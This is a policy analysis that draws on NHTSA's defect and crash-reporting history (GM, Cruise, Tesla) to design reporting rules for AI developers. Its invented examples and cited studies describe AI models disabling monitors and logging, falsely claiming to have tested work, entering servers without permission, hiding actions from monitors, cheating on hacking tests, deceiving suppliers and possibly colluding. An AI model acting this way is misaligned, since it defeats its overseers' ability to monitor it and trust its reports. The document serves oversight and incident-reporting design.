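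In November 2007 NHTSA considered a proposal to investigate air bag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion, but decided against it and kept no record of why. A senior official told staff to gather more information, but the employee responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over the task. In 2011 the agency compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked second for injury incidents and fourth for fatal ones, but the agency again did not open an investigation.

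NHTSA later told the Senate that it had examined the available information several times without finding enough evidence. The majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee blamed the agency's analysis (*Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2014). Both accounts could be right, because staff who treated the stalls and the air bags as separate problems would have found too little evidence about each.

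GM employees had described the stalls by 2005. An investigation that GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas found that the company had long treated them as a customer convenience issue instead of a safety issue. As long as GM did not consider the stalls a safety defect, it did not think the five-day deadline for reporting such defects applied.

### Too few readers

The TREAD Act required NHTSA to specify how it would review the data. By 2015 the agency had 13 people reviewing all the consumer complaints and manufacturer data, and four of them worked on early warning reports. One employee made the first check of about 330 complaints a day and spent half the day on other work, which left less than a minute for each complaint. That employee set aside about 90% of them.

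The DOT Office of Inspector General also found basic faults in NHTSA's statistics. NHTSA had not worked out what its test results would look like if there were no defects, so it couldn't distinguish a real trend from chance. Staff who interpreted the results told the auditors they had no training in statistics. NHTSA also used software to select field reports for people to read, but the software couldn't process some file formats, so some reports went unread for months or years.

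NHTSA did little to check what companies sent. Its head of defect investigations described the arrangement as an "honor system", and the agency had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' early warning records. Staff said some companies wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid the word "fire". NHTSA's requests for the documents behind the counts fell from an average of 23 a year between 2006 and 2009 to four a year between 2010 and 2014, because staff had too much other work.

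NHTSA was slow to improve. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) reported that NHTSA had developed a training plan for its investigators but had not carried it out. The last of the auditors' 2015 recommendations did not close until October 2024.

More staff alone might not have caught the GM defect, since two people did read the trooper's report. They also needed to understand what determines whether an air bag deploys. An AI regulator would also need people who can read an AI agent's log and recognize that the agent has disabled a monitor, even if the agent recorded this as fixing an error.

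### Ranking problems by severity and frequency

After the GM recalls, NHTSA adopted a more systematic way to choose what to investigate. NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), a study for Congress, explains the process:

1. A reviewer reads about an incident and identifies what failed and how dangerous the failure could be.
2. The reviewer searches complaints, field reports, and death and injury data for related incidents.
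3. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of affected vehicles gives a frequency. The reviewer also checks whether it is rising.
4. The reviewer places the problem in a matrix with severity on one side and frequency on the other. The score helps NHTSA set priorities and decide whether to investigate.

Reviewers are supposed to consider the most serious hazard a problem could cause. A car that stalls harmlessly in a parking lot can therefore get a high severity score, because the same stall could kill someone on a highway. The same approach suits a propensity finding, which may not have harmed anyone yet.

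Suppose an AI model performs 50 million tasks a month. Its developer finds that in 100,000 of them it falsely claimed to have tested its work, and in 10 it switched off logging. A list sorted by count would put the false claims first, but a matrix could give priority to the logging problem even though it occurred in only one in five million tasks.

The regulator would also have to know how much the numbers vary by chance. If the model switches off logging in an average of 10 tasks a month, and the cases are independent, chance alone will produce 14 or more cases in about one month out of seven, and 20 or more in about one month out of 300. A rise to 14 is therefore weak evidence that the model has become worse, but a rise to 20 deserves an explanation. NHTSA had not established this kind of baseline for its own tests.

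The accuracy of a matrix score also depends on the information NHTSA has about each incident. The list of deaths and injuries doesn't show how a defect allegedly caused the harm, so NHTSA has to ask the company for the claim, the police report and any data from the car's crash recorder. In 2021 it requested these for every fatal incident but for only 18% of nonfatal injuries. It had little information for choosing which injuries to ask about, because companies don't have to state how serious an injury was.

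In 2002 NHTSA declined to define "serious injury", partly because a definition would have required companies to make subjective judgments and might have delayed reports while they gathered medical details. An AI regulator could avoid these problems by asking developers to describe the behavior and having its own staff rate the severity.

### NHTSA's verdict on its own data

Congress ordered the 2023 study in the 2021 infrastructure law. NHTSA concluded that the most effective early warning data were copies of non-dealer field reports and claims of death, injury and property damage. Foreign recalls and service bulletins, which companies report under separate rules, were also among the most useful. Counts of consumer complaints and field reports were the least effective and took a lot of work to produce.

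Records of individual incidents are better than counts, partly because an analyst can add up the records but can't recover the incidents from a count. NHTSA therefore wanted more of these records, and sooner.

| Data | Current rule | 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Listed quarterly | Listed monthly, with more detail and the severity of injuries |
| Property damage claims | Counted quarterly | Listed monthly, one by one |
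| Field reports | Copies sent quarterly, except those from dealers | Electronic records sent monthly, including those from dealers |
| Consumer complaints | Counted quarterly | Possibly counted only when NHTSA asks |
| Service bulletins and similar notices | Sent monthly | Sent every two weeks, with clear rules for software updates |
| Internal safety evaluations | No general duty | Listed every two months |

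Carmakers can change how a car brakes or steers by sending it new software, but they have interpreted their duty to report such changes inconsistently. So NHTSA considered requiring them to report all updates that fix bugs or change the performance of certain systems, such as brakes. AI regulators would face a similar problem, because a developer can change a model's behavior without announcing it, and a regulator who didn't know about the update could not explain why the failure rate had changed.

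Even with all these improvements, NHTSA's analysis of individual incidents, apart from claims of death, injury or property damage, would draw on less than 10% of the data available to manufacturers. Most of the rest consists of warranty claims and complaints that customers send directly to the company. NHTSA proposed the list of internal safety evaluations so that it could ask companies what they had found in their data, rather than collect and search all of it itself.

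NHTSA said it expected to propose the changes as formal rules, but it doesn't appear to have done so as of December 2026. In February 2025, it announced that it would seek to extend the existing requirements unchanged for three years. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes how the agency has since eased the deadlines and other burdens of some safety rules at the industry's request, including those for seat belt reminders.

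### Carmakers' objections to listing internal evaluations

The sample list in the 2023 study has 21 columns. In them, a company would report the suspected failure and its possible effect, when and how it learned of the problem, the numbers of alleged incidents, injuries and deaths, and how many vehicles might be affected. It would also state the cause, the next steps and, if it closed the matter without a recall, its reasons.

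NHTSA had considered something similar in 2001 and dropped it. Manufacturers had argued that it was hard to define when an investigation began and that a reporting duty would discourage them from investigating. But in 2020 the agency required Hyundai, Kia and Daimler Trucks to file monthly lists under settlements over alleged violations of vehicle safety law.

Auto Innovators opposed extending this to the whole industry. It pointed out that possible problems come from factories, suppliers and tests of future models as well as cars on the road, and that each company investigates them differently. At the start of an investigation, nobody knows the cause or the number of affected cars, so most of the 21 columns would be empty. Engineers would have to keep updating the list while trying to solve the problem.

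The objection about empty columns is easy to answer, because a company could write "unknown" and still give a useful early warning. The burden of updating is a better argument, but Auto Innovators may have exaggerated it for the related proposal on deaths and injuries. It assumed that someone would review each of 18,224 claims every month, and calculated that companies would have to check records 437,376 times over two years. NHTSA had proposed monthly reports but had not yet said which new information would require an update, and a rule could limit updates to important changes.

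The objection that "internal investigation" has no clear definition is the hardest to answer. The settlements avoided the problem by letting NHTSA and each company agree on the scope and form of the list. Negotiating with each company would be impractical for the whole vehicle industry, but a regulator could reasonably do it for the handful of companies that train frontier AI models.

### Monthly counts of flagged AI behavior

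Developers that use automated monitors already generate flags, and sending a monthly count of them would take little work. A count can reveal a change that no single case would, but NHTSA's experience suggests that totals would be of little use by themselves.

Developers would need to break down each count by model version and give a denominator, such as the number of tasks the model performed. NHTSA has trouble matching failure records to production figures because the product names in them don't always agree. It wanted to link the two through vehicle identification numbers. An AI developer could attach the exact model version to every flag.

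A change in the monitor can also look like a change in the model. Suppose a developer reports 20 flags per million tasks in May, installs a better monitor, and reports 50 per million in June. If the new monitor finds 48 per million in May's records, the model has hardly changed. Whenever a developer replaces a monitor, it should run the old and new monitors on the same sample and report both results.

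Developers should also count behavior seen in deliberate tests separately from behavior seen in ordinary use. NHTSA has run into this problem with service campaigns, in which a carmaker invites owners to have a part repaired whether or not it has failed. The repairs count as warranty claims, so a successful campaign looks like a surge in failures and often sets off NHTSA's statistical alarm. Similarly, a developer that spent June trying to provoke deception would report far more of it than in May.

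The GM case shows the risk of making companies choose a single category. If a model enters a server without permission and then deletes the log, the developer should count the incident under both unauthorized access and tampering with records. The regulator should also publish answers to questions about how to classify incidents, so that companies don't each develop their own system.

### Copies of internal incident write-ups

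The closest AI equivalent of a field report is the account staff write after investigating a model's misbehavior. It can describe what the model was asked to do, what it did instead and what stopped it. A regulator who received these accounts from several companies could notice that different models had got around the same kind of safeguard, which a count of incidents would not show.

If ten developers each sent 30 write-ups a month, the regulator would receive about 15 every working day, compared with NHTSA's 450 field reports. A small team of specialists could read them all without needing software to choose which ones to open.

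Companies might respond by writing less. NHTSA found that some carmakers operate in a way that produces no field reports they must submit, and the reports it receives range from a few lines to a full analysis. An AI rule would therefore have to require a write-up whenever staff confirm a serious behavior. Employees who know that a regulator will read their words may also choose milder ones, just as "fire" became "strange odor". The regulator could make this riskier for the company by requesting the original logs for a random sample of write-ups.

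### A list of open safety evaluations

A list of open evaluations would reveal problems earlier than counts or write-ups, because a company would have to mention a problem while still trying to understand it. It would be especially useful for propensity findings, which often begin as a few odd results that nobody can yet explain.

The rule would need a definition of "evaluation" that doesn't depend on how worried the company is. GM considered the stalling of its cars an inconvenience, so it might have left it off a list of *safety* evaluations in good faith. An AI rule could name the behaviors, such as disabling a monitor, gaining unauthorized access or deceiving the developer's staff. A developer would list any inquiry into one of these behaviors that it had assigned to someone and not resolved within two weeks, whatever it called the inquiry.

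An entry could be much shorter than NHTSA's 21 columns, as this invented example shows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Model switches off logging during long programming tasks |
| Version and use | Version 7, used by 400 employees |
| First noticed | May 4, by an automated monitor |
| Cases so far | 6 in 90,000 tasks |
| Cause | Unknown |
| Next step | Repeat the tasks in an environment where the model cannot change the logging |
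| Status | Open |
| Reason, if closed without restricting the model | Not applicable |

The last item may be the most valuable. If the company closes the evaluation because it considers the behavior harmless, the regulator can ask for the evidence while the model is still in use. If the behavior later causes harm, there will be a record of what the company knew and why it stopped looking. NHTSA's failure to record why it rejected the 2007 proposal on GM shows that regulators should keep such records too.

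A duty to list evaluations could still discourage companies from opening them. Engineers might discuss a strange result informally for weeks to avoid officially assigning anyone to it. This is a serious weakness, and the regulator could reduce it only by checking the lists against other evidence, such as the monitor's flags. If the monitor had flagged disabled logging six times and the company had listed no evaluation, the regulator would have good reason to ask questions.

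The list should come first of the three kinds of data, because a small agency could use it to decide which write-ups and logs to request. California could ask for it in the quarterly summaries that large developers already file, whose contents SB 53 leaves open. A monthly list would be better because developers replace their models so quickly. According to Auto Innovators, federal paperwork rules normally discourage agencies from requiring reports more often than quarterly, so a federal agency that wanted a monthly list would have to show a "substantial need".

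### What companies can withhold as privileged

Carmakers don't have to submit field reports covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, or by the "work product" rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. This exemption probably matters most in the worst cases, because a company that expects a lawsuit will involve its lawyers early. An AI developer whose model had broken into another company's computers would probably do so too.

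NHTSA's 2023 proposal would have made companies identify privileged field reports and summarize the parts that aren't privileged. Auto Innovators replied that even the existence of some reports may be confidential, that disclosing their existence could be taken as giving up the privilege, and that people suing a company could use the disclosures to find documents to demand. These concerns are reasonable for a company in court, but the proposal did not ask for the lawyers' advice itself.

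US law generally protects what people tell their lawyers but not the underlying facts. An AI rule could therefore require specific facts, not just copies of documents the company has written. The developer would have to keep the logs and report the model version, what the model did, and the numbers of cases and tasks, even if its lawyers had directed the investigation. It could withhold its lawyers' opinion on whether the company was liable.

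## Ordering fast reports on a new technology

NHTSA learned very little about automated vehicles from early warning reports, which arrive only quarterly and don't show whether a car had automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* lists these gaps as reasons for the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report serious crashes within days of learning of them. NHTSA issued the order without a new statute, so it is a useful precedent for regulators who can't wait for a legislature to pass an AI law.

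### An order to named companies

Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect data from the public. NHTSA requested it on June 28, 2021, in its *Emergency Clearance Request* (2021). The agency issued the order the next day and served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Companies had to start reporting ten days after receiving the order. An ordinary federal regulation usually takes more than a year.

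NHTSA can change its list of companies that must report. It expects to add about four a year and has told some that they no longer need to report. A list would suit frontier AI because there are few developers and because a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 computing operations, can become outdated. However, a new company would not have to report until the regulator noticed it and added it to the list.

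NHTSA's legal power to order reports is harder to copy. NHTSA could act because automated driving software counts as "motor vehicle equipment" under existing law. No US agency supervises AI models in the same way. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports, but it has mostly used this power for one-time studies.

### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 16, 2025, requires a report of a crash on a public road if the automated system was on at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it, and if the crash had one of the outcomes below.

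| Most serious outcome | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to the hospital for treatment, a pedestrian or cyclist hit, or an air bag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
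| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The 30-second window covers crashes in which the system returns control to the driver just before impact, or the driver is confused about whether the system is in control. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the system didn't turn on. A company must report a crash whether or not it thinks its system caused it, so it can't avoid a report by blaming the other driver. The order also covers prototypes on public roads.

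The five days include weekends and holidays. A company missing some of the information must send what it has. If it later receives important new information about any of nine items, such as whether the system was on or how badly someone was hurt, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. When a carmaker and a software supplier are both responsible for a vehicle, only one has to report, unless the other has different information.

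A company that fails to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully" risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA issued the current version of the order on April 24, 2025, and the duty lasts three years from that date.

### What counts as notice

The five days start when the company receives "notice" of the crash. The order defines notice as information "from any internal or external source and in any form", such as vehicle data, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. A company has notice once it knows of "facts or alleged facts" that would make the crash reportable, whether or not it has verified them.

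Suppose a driver emails a carmaker on Thursday, October 1, 2026, claiming that the car hit a cyclist while driver assistance was on. The carmaker has no data from the car and doubts the story, but its five-day report is still due on Tuesday, October 6. On October 20 it recovers the car's log, which confirms that the system was on. The update is due on Monday, November 16, because November 15 is a Sunday and only five-day reports remain due on a weekend.

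If the deadline had depended on the carmaker's own conclusion, no report would have been due until after October 20, and the carmaker could have delayed it further by not reading the log. The five-day deadline for reporting a safety defect has this flaw, and New York's 72-hour deadline for AI incidents partly shares it.

In 2026 some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of reports. NHTSA refused, explaining that the order is meant to produce reports "while the evidence is still fresh" and that verification would delay them. It also investigates some crashes itself and compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints.

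However, the order doesn't require companies to look for crashes, so a company may never have notice of some. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, calls this a significant weakness. It cites a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system. Ford's program for evaluating the system collected data from its cars but was not designed to transmit crash data. Ford learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after the crash, and of a crash in Philadelphia when NTSB investigators called a month after it happened.

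Consumer Reports wants to require any company that is technically able to receive data from its vehicles, or to monitor their performance, to identify and report incidents. NHTSA kept its definition and pointed out that the definition already covers information from any source, not just vehicle data. This doesn't really answer the objection, which concerns information that companies could receive but don't.

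### From one day to five

NHTSA has amended the order three times, and most of the substantive changes have made it less demanding.

| Version | In effect | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | June 2021 | Serious crashes reported within one day, others involving automated driving monthly |
| First amendment | August 2021 | None of substance |
| Second amendment | May 2023 | Five days for less serious crashes; new definition of "engaged"; clearer definition of notice |
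| Third amendment | June 2025 | Five days for all serious crashes; fewer minor crashes, updates and duplicates |

*NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes the second amendment as partly a response to industry concerns. The third amendment went further in addressing them. Until 2025, companies had one day to report a crash in which someone died or went to the hospital, or that involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and had to update the report within ten days. Commenters complained that this was burdensome, didn't help NHTSA and made errors more likely. Companies also had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays.

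NHTSA accepted most of this. Its staff often did not follow up for several days, and most companies contacted the agency directly about especially noteworthy crashes anyway. The third amendment also stopped requiring reports of driver assistance crashes in which the worst outcome was a towed vehicle, and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that the industry's annual reporting burden fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208, which equals about nine full-time jobs across more than 100 companies.

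For car crashes, these reasons are fairly convincing, because getting a report sooner doesn't help if nobody reads it until the fifth day. They are weaker for AI, because a crash is over by the time the company reports it, but a model that has disabled a monitor may still be running thousands of other tasks. An AI regulator with the staff to act on urgent reports therefore has a better argument for a very short deadline.

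NHTSA must ask OMB to renew its approval of the data collection every three years, separately from the order. OMB last approved it on March 6, 2023, and NHTSA opened the renewal on March 4, 2026. Most of the 14 comments supported another three years. NHTSA sent the request to OMB in May without changing the order. It declined to require reports of near misses, to drop driver assistance from the order, or to change the deadline from five calendar days to five business days, as Auto Innovators wanted.

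In its notice, NHTSA asks for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the earlier approval had lapsed. Under federal law, nobody has to respond to a collection of information that lacks a valid OMB approval number, so a late renewal can give companies an excuse not to report. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would remove the expiry date.

An expiry date would be useful in an AI reporting rule, since the behaviors worth reporting may change between 2026 and 2029. But the regulator should have to start its review at least a year before that date, so that the reporting duty doesn't lapse because of slow paperwork.

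### What the crash data show

In June 2022 NHTSA published its first summary of the reports, covering about ten months. It counted 392 crashes involving driver assistance, of which Tesla had reported 273, and 130 involving automated driving. The numbers are now much larger. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year:

- 3,704 first reports of driver assistance crashes
- 2,810 five-day reports of automated driving crashes
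- 2,615 monthly reports of lesser automated driving crashes
- 445 updates

The 2022 figures don't show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, explains that some carmakers learn of a crash almost immediately because the car transmits data to them. Others wait for an owner to call, and may never find out whether driver assistance was on. If two carmakers' systems are each involved in 100 serious crashes, one might report 95 and the other 20, which would make the more diligent company look almost five times as dangerous.

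Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the data. Some commenters wanted NHTSA to collect mileage. It replied that the order is an early warning system, not a way to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

The raw counts are also unreliable. Before the 2025 amendment, several companies often reported the same crash, which sometimes confused NHTSA staff. The agency tries to match these reports, but a missing or incorrect vehicle identification number can prevent a match. Some companies also classified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. And because the 2025 amendment narrowed the reporting criteria, a drop in reports after June 2025 wouldn't show that the roads had become safer.

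The reports have been more useful for finding individual crashes to investigate. NHTSA says the reports on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations. In a 2025 investigation of traffic violations by Tesla's driver assistance, it cited at least nine of these reports by number. That investigation concerns how readily the system breaks traffic rules, which is close to a propensity. Reports triggered by outcomes can therefore help reveal a dangerous tendency, but only after some of the cars have crashed.

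### What companies can keep from the public

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. This is the opposite of the approach in California and Illinois, which exempt AI incident reports from their public records laws. A company can ask NHTSA to keep only three items confidential:

- the version of the automated system
- whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system was designed for
- the narrative, which describes what happened

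To keep part of the narrative from the public, the company must mark the exact words and send NHTSA a justification. NHTSA sees the full report either way. But once a company files a proper request, the information stays hidden until the agency's chief counsel rules on the request, so even a weak claim can keep it from the public for some time.

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing protected business information, even to state governments, and that it will keep reviewing what it can publish.

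The redactions limit what the public can learn about deaths. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported on a fatal New Jersey crash about which Tesla had redacted information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further cases in the federal records. Autopilot and FSD (Full Self-Driving) are different Tesla products, but neither headline specifies which one was on, probably because companies can redact the version.

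A short list of items that developers may keep confidential would work for AI, but it should not copy these three. If a developer could hide the model version, customers wouldn't know whether they were using the model that had misbehaved. It would be better to let developers withhold the details that would allow others to copy an attack.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

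Cruise knew of the crash immediately and filed its one-day report on time, as the notice rule intended. But the report's account ended just before the dragging, which showed a flaw in Cruise's software, and the ten-day update left out the dragging too. More than 100 employees knew about it by the afternoon after the crash, according to a review that the law firm Quinn Emanuel conducted for the company, so the omission was not a result of haste.

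California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had obtained the full video, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. The financial penalties came later and were small for a company of its size:

- **NHTSA:** $1.5 million in September 2024 for the incomplete reports, with at least two years of closer supervision.
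- **US Department of Justice:** $500,000 in November 2024. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case.
- **California Public Utilities Commission:** $112,500 in 2024 for withholding information from the commission.

Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The case also weakens one of NHTSA's reasons for giving up one-day reports, which was that companies tend to call about their worst crashes. Cruise did speak to NHTSA the day after the crash, but a company that calls promptly may not give a full account.

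### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with the order. Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened, although most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. It sent many of the reports in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and told the agency that it had fixed the problem.

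NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated September 25, lists more than 120 reports that may have been late. For each one, NHTSA asked when Tesla first received notice. The answer may depend on where the data were. If a faulty part in the car never sent the data, Tesla could reasonably argue that it had no notice. If the data were on Tesla's servers but unprocessed, the company had arguably "received" them in electronic form and missed the deadline. NHTSA therefore asked for a history of system outages as well as details of any faulty parts.

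In its September letter, NHTSA also asked for a list of reportable crashes that Tesla knew about from customers' claims but had not reported. In a revised letter dated October 10, NHTSA dropped that request and asked instead how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data do not confirm, and why it had not reported one crash that killed four people. A company that reports only the crashes its own data confirm is effectively waiting to verify allegations, which the definition of notice does not allow.

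Tesla sent an initial response on November 21, 2025, with a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covering parts of it. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry or announced a penalty. If it treated each of the listed reports as a separate violation and charged the maximum, the penalties would reach the limit of about $139 million after 41 days.

### Applying the order to AI behavior

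An AI law that copied the order's trigger would miss every laboratory finding. NHTSA would not receive a report if a driving system ran red lights in 5% of simulated trips, or even if it ran one on a public street without hitting anything. The order is therefore a poor model for deciding which AI findings to report. It is still a good model for deciding when a company knows enough about a specific event to report it.

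The notice rule works for vehicles because the listed outcomes are concrete enough that staff can easily tell whether a complaint alleges one, such as an air bag deploying. "The chatbot lied to me" would be a poor basis for an urgent report, since a popular developer might receive thousands of these complaints a day, but "Your agent logged in to our server without permission" is specific enough. For AI, the rule should therefore apply only to a short list of events, such as gaining unauthorized access or disabling a monitor. Findings about how often a behavior occurs would still need their own threshold.

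NHTSA's definition includes electronic information from inside the company, so a rule that copied it exactly would also start the clock whenever a monitor flagged a run. For automated flags, the clock should still start on the day a person reads the record. A duty to read serious flags promptly would resemble the one Consumer Reports wants for carmakers. The clock doesn't need to wait for the company to read an outside allegation, because a person has already judged the event worth mentioning.

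Suppose a hosting company emails an AI developer on Monday, November 2, 2026, to complain that the developer's agent broke into a server. The developer's logs are incomplete, and its staff suspect that a human attacker used a stolen account. If the developer has three working days to send a first notice, as drug companies do for a failed batch, the notice is due on Thursday, November 5. In it, the developer can describe the allegation and explain why its staff doubt it. The developer later sends an update if the logs show that the agent was responsible, or withdraws the notice and gives its evidence if they show a human attacker.

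## What a report on AI behavior should contain

A developer's first notice can be a few sentences long, but the update has to give people outside the company enough detail to judge the finding and, if possible, repeat the test. California's incident form is too short for reporting a tendency to misbehave, because the same model may misbehave often in one setup and almost never in another.

### Nine fields

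The table lists what a full report should state, with entries for an invented test of whether a model hides its actions from a monitor. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in the incident reporting format that the OECD published in 2025.

| Field | Invented entry | OECD format |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Version 7.2, build of May 28, used by employees only | Optional |
| Scenario and prompts | Repair a failing program while a monitor records every change; full prompts attached | Optional, as steps to reproduce the incident |
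| Tools and permissions | Can edit files, run commands and write to the monitor's log | Optional field for degree of autonomy |
| Number of runs | 1,000 (50 variants of the task, 20 runs each) | None |
| Number of failures | 45, of which 31 came from two variants | None |
| How failures were graded | Automated grader; two employees checked each flag; grader caught 30 of 40 known cases | None |
| Safeguards active | Command filter on, no human approval | None |
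| Severity, if it happened in use | Not applicable | Required |
| Changes since | Log moved out of the model's reach on June 9; no retest yet | Optional, as actions taken |

A report has to state the exact build of the AI system and any standing instructions the developer gives it, since the developer can change either without renaming the product.

The report needs to include the full prompts because a single sentence can change the result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Prompts that listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. A reader told only that "the model attempted hacking tasks" could not tell which of these rates to expect.

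Developers should report the dangerous actions that safeguards blocked as well as those they missed. If a model tries to switch off a monitor 60 times and a filter blocks 58 of the attempts, the report should include both the 60 attempts and the 2 that got through. The total indicates how prone the model is to this behavior, while the number that got through indicates how well the whole system contained it. That second number could rise quickly if a customer used the model without the filter.

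### Published formats

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD format. The format has 29 criteria, chosen from 88 found in four sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

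A developer could use this format for a finding that has harmed no one, because the severity scale starts at "hazard". But the developer would have to pick a type of harm, and would be guessing if the finding is a tendency. More seriously, the format has no place for the number of runs or failures. Its four sources describe AI systems, incidents and recalled products, so there was little reason to include test counts.

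The model's version is optional in the OECD format because the OECD wants anyone to be able to file a report, and a member of the public may not know which version was involved. Developers always know the version, and Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more criteria mandatory. A legislature could therefore adopt the OECD format for the public and require the nine fields from developers.

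CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, proposes a template with similar headings: the type of incident, the harm, technical data, who was affected and the circumstances. It also recommends an independent agency to investigate facts that nobody can establish by the time the report is due.

Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose a standard report for flaws rather than incidents. Outside researchers would send it to the developer, who could use it to reproduce the flaw and decide how urgent it is. Flaw reports suit propensity findings better than incident reports do, because a researcher can report a flaw before it causes an incident.

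Drug case reports combine fixed fields with a free narrative. Ball and Dal Pan, who work at FDA, explain that the narrative often contains valuable information missing from the fields. But many reports still have too little information to judge whether the drug caused the adverse event, and FDA has experimented with software that identifies them. An AI form should also include a narrative, and it should require the developer to state the number of runs.

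### Counts without a denominator

A *denominator* is the amount of use or testing that a count of failures is divided by to get a rate. Drug databases mostly lack one. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary drug study, gives an example from human medicine. In 2024 there were 727 reports of adverse reactions to paracetamol and 10 to meloxicam, an arthritis drug. Far more people take paracetamol, so it is probably not 72 times as dangerous.

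The FDA warns that its reports can't show how often an adverse event occurs in the population. The agency doesn't hear about every event, receives some reports twice, and gets more of them when a drug is in the news. Crash reports can't show how often crashes occur either, because companies don't have to state how many miles their vehicles drive.

User complaints can't establish how often AI models misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents, collected from public posts, in which users said AI agents misbehaved. An AI classifier labeled 237 of them as unauthorized access and rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the incidents, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so the collection can't show whether severe misbehavior happens once in a thousand tasks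 or once in a billion.

Laboratory tests do provide a denominator, but the developer has to say which one it used. In the hacking tests without a warning, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, and 26.1% without cheating. Cheated passes were therefore 15.4% of all runs but 37.1% of all passes. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% figure with an earlier NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of logs. If each log records one run, 15.4% is the fairer comparison. That is still about 50 times as high, though differences in models and grading may explain some of the gap.

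### What zero failures can hide

If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 test runs, the upper limit on its true failure rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. A model that fails at that rate would still have a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 runs without a failure, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 is about 0.05. For any large number of clean runs, dividing 3 by that number gives nearly the same limit.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the true rate | Failures that limit would allow in a million similar tasks |
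|---|---|---|
| 23 | 12% | 122,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer that reports "no failures in 1,000 runs" has not ruled out 3,000 failures in a million tasks. That figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the model may never fail. But 3,000 failures might be acceptable if the mistake is harmless and would be alarming if the model disabled a monitor each time.

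Some tests are much smaller. The row for 23 runs represents one model that Kouremetis found did not cheat before any warning. The totals imply that each model attempted each of the 23 tasks once per prompt. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these three models "do not collude" when they run competing vending machines in a simulation, but they played only four games together. If none of the four involved collusion, the upper limit on how often they collude is still 53% of games. Each game is stronger evidence than a single short run because a simulated year contains many chances to collude, but four games are too few to establish that collusion is rare.

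In the same test, all three models deceived their suppliers. A small sample is enough to show that a behavior can happen, since one confirmed case proves it, but not how often it happens. If a model misbehaves in one of six runs, its true rate of misbehavior could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 64%.

### Imperfect graders

The calculation for zero failures assumes that the grader would have caught any failure. NIST had people check every case of successful cheating that its software detected. This removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the software missed, and NIST, like AISI, warned that there could be some.

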